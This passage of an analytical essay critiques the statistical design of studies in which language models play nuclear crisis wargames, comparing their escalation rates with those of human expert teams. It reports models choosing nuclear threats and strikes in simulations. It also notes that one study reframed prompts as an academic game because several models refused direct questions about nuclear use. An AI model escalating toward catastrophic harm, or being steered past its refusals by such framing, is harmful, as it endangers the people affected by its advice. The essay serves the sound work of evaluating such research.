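In the same test, however, Claude Sonnet's launch rate for the English prompt rose from 40% to 93% when an added instruction told it to do in English what it was presumably already doing in English. That change was larger than the one from switching to Japanese in the main experiment. The interval of 25% to 58% around the original rate applies only to the exact text of that prompt, since adding a sentence that didn't change the crisis moved the rate far outside it.

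### Thousands of questions, five answers each

Repeating the same three histories more times can't show how a model responds to crises in general, which requires testing it on more crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. The rest deal with arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and attempts to stop it.

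The researchers created the 9,514 prompts in NDM Bench from scenarios by placing different countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses.

Jensen and colleagues don't treat those responses as 380,560 independent observations. They calculate a rate for each scenario, average the scenarios with equal weight, and resample whole scenarios to obtain their intervals. The reason follows from how the uncertainty in an average rate divides up:

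variance of the average = τ²/S + v/(S × R)

S is the number of scenarios and R is the number of times each is repeated. τ² measures how much the true rates differ between scenarios, and v is the chance variation in a single answer to a given scenario, averaged across scenarios. More repeats reduce only the error due to v.

Suppose a model's average strike rate is 20%, and its true rates in different scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A researcher who can afford 90 answers could divide them in several ways:

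| Scenarios | Repeats of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 18 points |
| 18 | 5 | 8 points |
| 90 | 1 | 4 points |

Asking every question once gives the best estimate of the model's average behaviour, but it can't show whether the model would answer the same question differently next time. Thirty repeats of three histories give a poor estimate of its average behaviour across crises, but they suit the language experiment because it compares languages within the same history, so differences between histories cancel out.

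Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that the models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses. It gives those two figures without explaining that a "nuclear option" includes threats, which account for nearly all of these choices. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of responses for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between countries could reflect their real nuclear policies. The added pressure shifted the rates by at most 8 percentage points, and the shift was significant for only three of the eight models.

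All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Fairly consistent models could still produce rates this low, since a model that picks the same option 90% of the time will give five identical answers only 59% of the time, and at 80% the figure drops to 33%. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options for each run, so a few disagreements may come from the order. More worryingly, the five answers to 24% of the escalation prompts included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from such prompts, so a single run would often have missed them.

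Five repeats give little information about a model's behaviour on any one prompt. If none of the five answers is nuclear, the model's true rate for that prompt could still be as high as 45%. NDM Bench therefore gives good estimates of averages over many situations but poor estimates for each situation, and the opposite is true of the language study.

### The same models, near 100% and under 2%

Both studies of single decisions tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Their launch rates in English ranged from 53% to 100% in the scripted game, but each chose nuclear use in less than 2% of escalation responses in NDM Bench.

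Chance can't explain a gap this wide, and collecting more answers in either study wouldn't close it, because the two situations are very different. Neither percentage is therefore a general rate at which GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons. In the scripted game, a launch guarantees victory and has no downside, the weapons are already armed, and the prompt describes the scenario as an academic game. Its author chose that framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. In NDM Bench, the model advises a named country in a situation that experts wrote to leave several answers open.

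The results for small changes in wording also seem to conflict. Rivera and colleagues found no significant effect on average scores, NDM Bench found effects of up to 8 points, and the instruction to reason in English moved Claude Sonnet's launch rate by 53 points in one game history. These differences probably depend partly on how consistent the model's choices were before the wording changed. In that history, Claude Sonnet launched in some runs and not in others, whereas GPT-5.2 launched almost every time and barely responded to language. Averages over many decisions combine both kinds of case, which dilutes the effect. Rivera and colleagues also ran too few simulations to detect anything but a large change.

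The studies agree on two points. Nuclear use was rare in NDM Bench and among the four fully trained models in the 2024 simulations, making up at most about 0.2% of those four models' actions. The prompts in both studies didn't make a nuclear strike the obvious way to win. Every study that repeated an identical set-up also found that at least some models changed their answers.

### What happens before the decision

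Repeating one fixed decision takes far fewer model responses than repeating a whole game. A single game in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues takes 112 responses. The same number of responses to one fixed decision would be enough to estimate a rate of 50% to within about nine percentage points.

The saving comes from leaving out everything that leads to the crisis. How often a model launches a nuclear strike in a whole game depends on two things:

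chance of a strike in a game = chance of reaching the crisis × chance of striking once there

Suppose each game has at most one crisis. Model A's play leads to a crisis in 5% of games, and it strikes in 90% of those crises. Model B's play leads to a crisis in 60% of games, and it strikes in 20% of them. A study that repeats only the crisis decision would make A look much more dangerous, but over whole games A would strike in 4.5% and B in 12%.

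A scripted history can also put a model in a position it would never have reached by itself. In the language study, every model reads that its own side armed its nuclear weapons in round nine, even when Alpha was already winning. Claude Opus never launched from that position in English or Japanese, but nobody knows whether it would have armed the weapons itself.

Single questions also leave out other ways to avoid a strike. Jensen and colleagues note that their models couldn't consult allies, send private signals or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A whole game can let a model try such steps and see how the opponent responds, if the rules allow them.

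Rivera and colleagues suggest combining the two designs by playing whole games, pausing just before a possible escalation and rerunning the decision many times from that point. The complete games would show how often play reaches a crisis, and the reruns would show whether the model's original choice was typical or rare.

If researchers rerun games only from moments when the model escalated, they will select too many moments when it was likely to escalate, and the reruns will overstate how often it escalates in crises generally. To avoid this, they would need to rerun from every point that meets a rule set in advance, such as the first turn after either side threatens a nuclear strike, whatever the model did next. Fifty reruns from one saved game would cover only one crisis, so the number of separate games would still limit what the experiment could show about crises in general.

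## Games with human players as comparison and precedent

Whether a model's escalation rate is high depends on what people would do in the same position. Payne compares his models' behaviour with the nuclear taboo, the norm against nuclear use that leaders have kept since 1945, and concludes that the taboo did little to restrain the models. But history is also a small sample, and Payne acknowledges that 80 years without nuclear use in a great-power crisis could partly reflect luck. Even 30 serious crises without nuclear use would not rule out a true rate of 9% per crisis.

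Games with human players offer another baseline, and researchers can repeat them. But each game needs a room full of experts for several hours, so comparisons often include as few human games as AI games, or fewer.

### Experts and models in the same Taiwan crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 107 national security experts and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful example of what such a comparison involves.

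The experts formed 21 teams, each advising the US president. In the first move, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the team recommends when to open fire and how to use a new AI-guided weapon. In the second move, whatever the team recommended, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the team plans a response. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to exploit the crisis or preserve the status quo, for eight combinations in total.

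In the AI games, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players, with backgrounds drawn from those of the real experts, and then gave the team's decision. Ten simulated teams played each of the eight combinations, for 80 games per model.

Teams could choose any number of the 7 actions in the first move and the 14 in the second, so each game produced 21 yes-or-no results. For each action, the researchers compared how often expert and simulated teams chose it and calculated a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 13 of the 21 actions, and GPT-4 showed none on 8. The experts and both models also changed their responses when China's posture changed.

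Both models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. They also relied more on the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 favoured fully automatic fire, while GPT-4 let the weapon choose targets but had a human decide whether to shoot. In the second move, both models chose more often than the experts to expand defence production and offer China economic incentives.

The experiment's results were more mixed than Payne's summary, which says that models were significantly more aggressive than humans. Without a simulated discussion, the models scored as less aggressive than the experts, and adding the discussion brought their scores closer to the experts'. The score counts 12 of the 14 actions in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence. As Jensen and colleagues point out, the game had no nuclear options, so it provides no human baseline for nuclear use.

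### Why 107 experts count as 21 observations

The members of each team talked to one another and submitted one plan, so the experiment has 21 human results. One persuasive member can move the whole team, so counting the experts separately would be the same mistake as treating turns from one game as independent.

Team decisions are also closer to what researchers want to measure, because leaders usually make such decisions with advisers. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, quote a player whose team "overruled and impeached" them as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A survey of individuals would have recorded this player's vote for nuclear use, even though the team decided against it.

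With so few teams, the human side contributes most of the uncertainty. For an action that about half of all teams choose, the approximate 95% margins for the difference between humans and a model are:

| Human teams | Model games | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80 | ±24 points |
| 21 | Unlimited | ±21 points |
| 48 | 80 | ±18 points |
| 48 | Unlimited | ±14 points |

Recruiting 27 more human teams would improve the comparison more than running a million more games with the model. A model could also choose an action 20 percentage points more or less often than the experts and still count as matching them.

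Lamparth and colleagues later recruited more teams, and an enlarged version of their paper has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. The human intervals narrowed, as expected. In the earlier version, an estimated 67% of human teams turned aggressive in the second move after a de-escalatory first move, with an interval of 48% to 86%. With 48 teams, the estimate is 65%, with an interval of 50% to 78%. For GPT-3.5, it is 85%, with an interval of 76% to 93%.

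The number of matching actions rose to 16 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4, which is surprising because more data should make real differences easier to find. Some of the original differences may have come from an unusual first batch of 21 teams.

The analysis may also have changed. In the published version, both models responded to the weapon's accuracy and neither to the crew's training. In the enlarged version, neither responded to accuracy and GPT-3.5 responded to training, even though most other figures for these two models are the same. I therefore trust the response to China's posture, which appears for every group in both versions, much more than the other treatment results.

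### One influential game or a hundred comparable ones

Organisers of human wargames have dealt with small samples for decades, partly by using different games for different purposes. Panda and Reddie distinguish exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games designed for repeated play, which can support inferences about what players tend to do.

A single exploratory game can be very influential. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. One game can show a plausible way for a limited nuclear war to spread, which is a problem for plans that assume it won't, but it can't show how often that would happen.

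*Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human-led council and an AI council each faced the same human China team, which responded to them separately. Because there was only one council of each kind, a difference between them could have come from the AI, from the particular people on the human council or from how the China team happened to respond. The game could suggest differences worth testing, but it couldn't establish that humans and models generally differ in those ways.

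Researchers who want to estimate rates or causal effects simplify the game, randomly vary one or two features and repeat it. In one of the larger examples, Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* reports an analysis of more than 400 matches of SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear conflict.

### Nuclear use in 115 human teams

The International Crisis War Game, the subject of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, is the most useful human precedent for nuclear AI wargames. It had 580 players in 115 teams at eleven locations. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour foments an uprising and claims a border region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote one response plan per scenario, choosing from 16 actions, and the first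 plan didn't affect the second scenario.

Schneider and colleagues wanted to know how cyber weapons affect nuclear decisions. They randomly gave teams a cyber exploit that could probably stop the other side from launching its nuclear weapons, a vulnerability to the same kind of attack, both, or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. For 115 teams, that gives a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the true rate. In the second, 9% did:

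| Condition | Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

Each condition had somewhat under 30 teams, so the 21% and 11% probably represent about six teams and three. Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, a pattern that chance would rarely produce (p is about 0.003 on these approximate counts). But chance could easily produce a difference of six teams against three (p is about 0.5), so the game can't show whether adding a vulnerability makes teams with an exploit more cautious. The game had 115 teams, many times more than most wargames, but it produced only nine or ten cases of nuclear use to analyse.

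The players' written plans and surveys helped explain the pattern. Players with a vulnerability more often said that it held them back, whereas some theories predict that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons will use them early. Players with an exploit tended to be confident in it and to combine it with attacks on the other side's nuclear forces.

The human 9% is a share of single decisions, so it can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, which is a share of games. If each of the roughly 31 decisions in one of Payne's games carried an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, about 95% of games would contain at least one case. Payne's models reached the tactical threshold in 5% to 10% of decisions, close to the human figure.

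Humans would not necessarily have matched the models. A human team that refused to use nuclear weapons once would probably refuse again, so the share of long human games with a strike might be far below 95%. The human teams were also already facing an invasion, whereas the decisions in Payne's games include those from the early turns of each crisis. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages how much more willing the models were.

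### Twenty-nine players and one significant difference

Random assignment doesn't help much if the sample is tiny. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players' state had to protect an ally from a nuclear rival, whose scripted moves became more violent over three rounds. In one half of the experiment, players were told how capable the rival's military AI was, and in the other half they were not.

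CSIS found no significant difference in the kinds of response players chose in the first round, how severe those responses were, which parts of the rival's military network they targeted, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation in either later round. It did find a significant difference in the third round, when players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities chose more aggressive conventional attacks.

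The data are too limited to support the report's conclusion that the balance of AI capabilities did not alter players' approach to managing the crisis. Even if all 29 players were independent, a difference would have to be large, about one standard deviation, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The one positive result is also uncertain, because six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

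The players weren't independent either, since those in the same treatment group discussed the crisis together. Two exercises with two treatment groups each make four discussions. If each discussion counts as one observation, comparing two with two can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.33. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players. Until it has them, the result about conventional attacks is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger experiment.

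### Why human games can't simply be larger

Besides the difficulty of recruiting experts, researchers face a three-way trade-off between analytical utility, realism and player engagement, which Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) describe in *Wargames as Data*. A simple game with few choices produces data that researchers can compare easily, but it may leave out details that would change a real decision. Adding those details makes causes harder to separate, and adding options increases the number of games needed for a significant result. Players who are bored or feel that their choices have no consequences may choose carelessly.

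Reddie and colleagues place the International Crisis War Game close to the analytical end. Its fictional countries and scripted adversary keep the games comparable, but players never see an opponent react to them, which could make them less involved. Even small design choices can affect how players interpret a game. While developing SIGNAL, the researchers found that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia, although it wasn't labeled as Russia.

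The human baseline can change with the game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes political-military games run in the 1950s by two groups at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Players in the mathematicians' games launched nuclear weapons quickly, while those in the social scientists' games showed restraint. The article attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' games, which engaged players' emotions. An average across both sets of games would not represent the human rate of nuclear use in either.

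AI wargames avoid part of this trade-off. Researchers can run a complicated game hundreds of times because they don't have to keep human players interested for 40 turns or find a time when six officials are free. But engagement also encourages people to act as they would in a real crisis, and a model's ability to finish a long game doesn't replace that effect. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

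### What games between models are evidence of

Panda and Reddie think that using AI-only games to study human crises is a "category error". They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional habits, knowledge they may never have put into words, and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers. Without human players, the game lacks the judgement it was meant to study. AI-only games can still show how language models behave, which Panda and Reddie consider a legitimate subject.

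Panda and Reddie add that escalation by models isn't surprising even if models do reflect something human. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and much less is about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie present this as a plausible explanation and acknowledge that they can't tell how models weigh these influences. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help run games and analyse notes from human players.

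Payne agrees that his tournament is about machine psychology, but he hopes models could also play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people and would take decades to observe in history. He says the key is calibration, which means establishing where models do and don't imitate human strategic reasoning. So far, his evidence for calibration consists of resemblances, such as the one between GPT-5.2's optimism and human wishful thinking. He has no human games of the same scenarios to calibrate against.

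More games could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could run the International Crisis War Game with models and check whether an exploit raises the models' nuclear use while a vulnerability alone doesn't. Matching the direction of such effects would be better evidence than matching one overall rate, which a model could do by chance. Researchers would need new variations of the game, because recent models may have been trained on the published results. They would also need more human teams, since nine or ten cases of nuclear use provide a very imprecise benchmark.

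A model could still match human averages for different reasons than the human players had. When Lamparth and colleagues described every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, the teams' choices didn't change significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed. Such a model might reproduce an average team's choices but not show what happens when a cabinet is split or has an unusually reckless leader, and those cases may matter most.

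Each human game checks only the scenario played, so more games can't settle whether a model that agrees with human players in tested scenarios would also agree with them in untested ones, where a simulation would be most useful. More games also can't show that experts in a seminar room act as leaders would with real cities at risk. This is a limitation of human wargames themselves, so a model perfectly calibrated to them would have the same limitation.

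## Whether a result survives a change of rules, scenario or model

A confidence interval accounts only for chance differences between repeats of the same set-up. The interval of 76% to 99.9% for tactical nuclear use in Payne's tournament applies to reruns with the same models, scenarios, pairings and rules. It cannot be used to predict what would happen in an eighth scenario, with a newer version of Claude, or in a game where destroying a city loses a player points.

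Running one model a thousand times won't reveal its bias. League and Dawson compare the problem to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing it a hundred times gives a very precise weight that is still wrong.

Adl and Williams ran 3,604 games of a crisis over Greenland, with eight models playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada (*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, 2026). All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level. With that many games, sampling error on an overall escalation rate would be less than two percentage points, but the rate would still depend on how many games used each type of prompt.

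### Two versions without nuclear strikes and one with them

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute. In the first version, the models chose their own aims, and the states avoided war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. The second version added new tactical nuclear weapons for Red, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

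The evidence is thin. League and Dawson mention "just a few runs each" and elsewhere call the work a three-run study, and they give no counts. If each version had three runs, with nuclear strikes in all three runs of the last version and in none of the other six, chance would produce that split only about 1% of the time. But the second and third versions give the best test of the new objective, and comparing three runs with three can't produce a p-value below 0.10. With one run per version, the results would provide almost no statistical evidence.

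League and Dawson's models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson don't know whether the open-ended moves or the freedom to set goals explains why their first results differed from his.

Free-form moves also change how results are decided. Fixed rules can work out the result when a model picks "limited nuclear use" from a menu, but when it writes its own plan, someone or something has to judge what the plan achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this judgment as a possible source of escalation in open-ended games where a language model does the judging. A comparison between menus and free text would therefore need the same method of judging for both, or it would test two changes at once.

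### Objectives or training text

League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game gives its players. Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training text, which contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. If League and Dawson are right, the earlier studies are, in their words, "measures of the harness, not the models", where the harness is the software and rules that run the game.

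Their third version suggests that objectives explain at least the change in results. If the same models played throughout, their training text was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues also offer weak support, because GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions when the nations it played had no goals.

But objectives can't explain why models differ in the same game. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no nuclear actions in ten runs and GPT-4-Base took 204, although both had the same goals and rules. This comparison doesn't clearly support Panda and Reddie either, because the two models share most of their training text. The difference seems to come from GPT-4's later training, which GPT-4-Base lacks.

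The two explanations could also both hold. Panda and Reddie note that the prospect of defeat drove many models to nuclear escalation, and they argue that the training text presents victory as better than defeat. An instruction to settle a dispute on one's own terms makes anything short of victory a failure. The instruction could therefore put models under pressure to avoid defeat, and the training text could lead them to respond by escalating.

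To separate some of these possibilities, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. Half the runs would use a menu and half free text, and within each half the model would either receive a goal or choose its own. With 240 runs, each of the four combinations would have 60. That would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 18 percentage points from either change. To have the same chance of detecting whether giving the model a goal matters more with a menu than with free text, the two effects would have to differ by about 36 points.

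This would be a good test of their own explanation, but it couldn't rule out Panda and Reddie's, because every run would use a model trained on the same text. Testing the effect of that text would require training otherwise similar models on different material, for example with more writing about how wars end.

### Deadlines that come with a story

The most striking result of the 21-game study has a similar problem. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold far more often with a deadline than without one, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.003). But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, which also differed from the no-deadline scenarios in what the player stood to lose.

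| Scenario | Deadline | What the player stands to lose | Highest rungs GPT-5.2 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | The confidence of its allies | 125 to 250 |
| Rising and declining powers | None | Its standing in the world | 175 to 450 |
| Mineral rights | Turn 15 | Its technological and economic position | 450 to 725 |
| Standoff | Turn 12 | A vital territory | 850 to 950 |
| Overthrow | Turn 20 | Its government and independence | 725 to 1000 |
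| Surprise attack | Turn 15 | National survival | 950 to 1000 |

The scores of 1000 are the two accidents.

Payne acknowledges the problem in a footnote but argues that the deadline is still the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. His argument would be more convincing if the scenarios within each group had little in common apart from having or lacking a deadline. But two of the four deadline scenarios threaten the state's existence, and none of the scenarios without a deadline does. In the standoff, Alpha is also told that its conventional forces are weaker and that it must rely on nuclear deterrence.

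The mineral-rights scenario is the best evidence for Payne's interpretation. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons or threaten the state's survival, yet GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in both of its games there. On turn 15 of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and had no turns left to recover. However, this scenario also has a winner-takes-all rule, which could matter as much as the time limit. GPT-5.2 escalated further in the scenarios with more frightening stories, so the story probably has some effect of its own, though GPT-5.2 played only two games in each scenario.

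Playing the same story with and without a deadline would be a cleaner comparison, and Payne may already have some of the data. In an appendix, he mentions early rounds of the surprise-attack scenario in which the deadline wasn't enforced and GPT-5.2 de-escalated. He also quotes from turn 18 of a standoff game and turn 40 of a mineral-rights game, well past their limits of 12 and 15 turns. These are probably trial games outside the 21. If so, counts from them would be more useful for this question than another set of games in the original design.

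*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied only the deadline, in a much simpler game. In each round, two copies of a model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game lasted at most ten rounds. The prompt didn't give the number of rounds in the baseline condition, but in the deadline condition it stated that there were exactly ten.

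Four models each played 20 games per condition. War broke out in 52 of the 80 baseline games (65%) and in all 80 games where the models knew when the game would end. The actual limit on the game's length was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the models knew about it.

Chupilkin's result makes it more plausible that deadlines affected Payne's games, but the reason may be different. In Chupilkin's simple game, peace is worth keeping only if there are later rounds to protect. Nothing comes after round ten, so both players have every reason to attack then. A player who expects this has a reason to attack in round nine, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. In Payne's deadline games, GPT-5.2 usually escalated because it was losing and had run out of time, a reason that doesn't apply to a player who is ahead.

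### Rules that decide who wins

Payne's rules for winning also encourage escalation, because territory decides the winner and the side on the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' rungs. Nuclear exchanges can destroy up to 70% of a side's conventional forces in a turn, which makes later turns harder for that side, but neither these losses nor civilian deaths count in the final result. GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric" in one of its overthrow games.

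One rule gives players a reason to cross the tactical threshold. Until one side takes an action scoring at least 450, threats against cities (850 or 950) gain only as much territory as a threat against military forces (350). Suppose the opponent is fighting an all-out conventional war, which scores 100. A threat against its cities counts as a gap of 250 points before anyone has used a nuclear weapon and 750 afterwards, so a tactical strike makes later threats against cities three times as valuable.

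Payne included this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening nuclear war and starting one, and he uses territory to represent strategic advantage in general. Both choices are reasonable for a game, but they mean that his 95% figure partly reflects how models play when nuclear use gains territory and the resulting casualties don't affect the score. He didn't run the scenarios under a different victory rule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

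Results also changed with the rules in *Age of LLM* (2026), where two models play a strategy game that either can win with nuclear weapons, by conquering the opponent's base or through an ultimatum. Nuclear weapons decided all 18 matches under the original rules. The designers then halved the strength of the bases to make conquest easier and changed some other rules. Under the new rules, 28 of 36 matches ended in a nuclear victory, four in conquest, three in an ultimatum and one in peace.

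The nuclear share fell from 100% to 78% under the new rules. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about 4% of the time. Pooling all 54 matches gives 85%, which isn't accurate for either set of rules. The rules don't explain everything, because most winners under the new rules still used nuclear weapons, even though those victories took an average of 19 turns and the four conquests took 12.

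### The pairing behind the one exception

The only game of Payne's 21 without tactical nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. The 95% therefore depends on how often each model met each opponent, which was the researcher's decision. The same results give quite different percentages under other schedules:

| Which games count | Games with tactical nuclear use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's schedule | 20 of 21 | 95% |
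| Only games between different models | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| All six pairings, weighted equally | | 83% |
| Only self-play | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Rivera and colleagues used only self-play. If Payne had run just his self-play games, with the same results, his headline figure might have been 67%, though from only three games.

The per-game count rarely reflects GPT-5.2's restraint against other models. GPT-5.2 played four games against Claude and Gemini without a deadline, and all four reached the tactical threshold. GPT-5.2 crossed it in one of these games, and only the opponent did in the other three. A tournament with fewer aggressive opponents could have had a much lower rate even if GPT-5.2 behaved the same way.

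Almost nothing is known about how restrained GPT-5.2 is against itself. That pairing played only one game, with no nuclear use, so the 95% interval for its rate of nuclear use runs from 0% to 97.5%. The game also used the alliance scenario, which has no deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight of its deadline games against other models, so two copies of it might well have done so in the mineral-rights scenario.

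### More scenarios or more repeats

If results depend this much on the scenario, a researcher with a limited budget has to choose between replaying the same scenarios and writing new ones. The formula used earlier for NDM Bench, the set of nuclear questions by Jensen and colleagues, also applies to whole games. It divides the variance between scenarios by the number of scenarios, divides the chance variance within scenarios by the total number of games, and adds the two results.

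Suppose nuclear use occurs in 70% of games on average, and the true rates in different scenarios have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The between-scenario variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. A single yes-or-no result from a randomly chosen scenario has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.1475 for chance variation within scenarios.

With seven scenarios and three runs of each, the variance is 0.0625/7 + 0.1475/21 = 0.016. Its square root is the standard error, about 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points. Other designs give:

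| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 12.6 points |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 9.6 points |
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 10.0 points |
| 21 | 3 | 63 | 7.3 points |

Playing each of the seven scenarios 100 times takes 700 games instead of the original 21, but gives almost the same precision as playing 21 scenarios once each. Even unlimited repeats couldn't bring the error below 9.4 points, because seven scenarios are a small sample of possible crises. Playing 63 games over 21 scenarios gives a better estimate than playing 700 over seven.

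This assumes the aim is to learn about crises in general. If a researcher cares only about those seven scenarios, the differences between them aren't a source of error, and 700 games would give a standard error of about 1.5 points. Both figures are correct, but reporting the smaller one for crises in general would claim more than six times the precision the data provide. The formula also treats the scenarios as a random sample, whereas researchers usually pick crises they expect to be interesting. Twenty-one variations on a surprise attack would provide much less information about crises in general than 21 different crises.

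Running each scenario only once can't separate differences between scenarios from chance. If 15 of 21 scenarios end in nuclear use, the model might have roughly a 70% chance of using nuclear weapons in every scenario, or it might always use them in 15 scenarios and never in the other six. The difference matters a lot to a government, because in the second case it could learn which situations are dangerous. A few repeats of each scenario would start to show which explanation is closer to the truth.

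Payne's tournament falls between these designs. It has about three games per scenario, but they usually involve different models, so few are true repeats. The closest are two surprise-attack games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, apparently with the sides swapped. Each model won one, and two games are too few to tell whether the results differed because of the change of side or by chance.

### Models that newer versions have replaced

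Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and they have. He used Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and a preview release of Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, which played in *Age of LLM*, and GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* covers the public release of GPT-5.6.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 21 games in Payne's tournament with newer models. The nearest substitute is NDM Bench, which includes GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in NDM Bench, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical nuclear threshold in somewhere between 6% and 14% of its decisions in Payne's tournament.

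Claude's lower rate in NDM Bench doesn't establish that it became more restrained, because the task changed along with the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and also had a lower rate in NDM Bench, at under 2% of responses compared with 3% to 8% of its decisions in the tournament. At least part of Claude's fall could therefore come from the change of task. The measures also differ, since Payne's threshold includes threats against cities and NDM Bench counts threats separately. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the specific model versions they tested.

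That caution seems right. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base share a maker and a version number but behaved very differently in the 2024 simulations, so a result for Claude Sonnet 4 isn't a safe guide to how its successors will behave.

Payne offers some evidence that the models' characters persist across studies. In an earlier study of repeated prisoner's dilemma games, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found Google's models ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. He sees striking parallels in the nuclear tournament. But even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six, because there are only six ways to match three descriptions to three companies. GPT-5.2 fits the cooperative description only in games without a deadline.

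The number of models tested limits claims about "AI" in general, just as the number of scenarios limits claims about crises in general. If the true rates of different models had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over three models would have a standard error of about 12 points from the choice of models alone. Running more scenarios or more repeats would not reduce that error.

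Rerunning the tournament would be easy to organise, because Payne published his code and the whole tournament probably cost very little. To attribute a change in results to the models, researchers would have to keep the scenarios, pairings and rules the same, and ideally play the old models again alongside the new ones. They can't replay the old models once a company withdraws them. League and Dawson suggest storing models locally, which also prevents a provider from updating a model in the middle of a study. But the most advanced commercial models, which governments may be most likely to use, usually can't be stored this way.

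A rerun of the same size would also detect only large changes. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 12 of its 14 seats, so a newer version would have to cross it in six or fewer of 14 for the difference to be statistically significant.

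## What close reading of a few games can establish

A tournament too small to measure how often a behaviour occurs can still contain useful evidence. Payne's transcripts record what each side forecast, announced and ordered on every turn, along with the reasons it gave. Organisers of human wargames learn from such material, for example, which intelligence players ignore or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. Panda and Reddie call these "process-oriented inferences".

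### What each kind of claim needs

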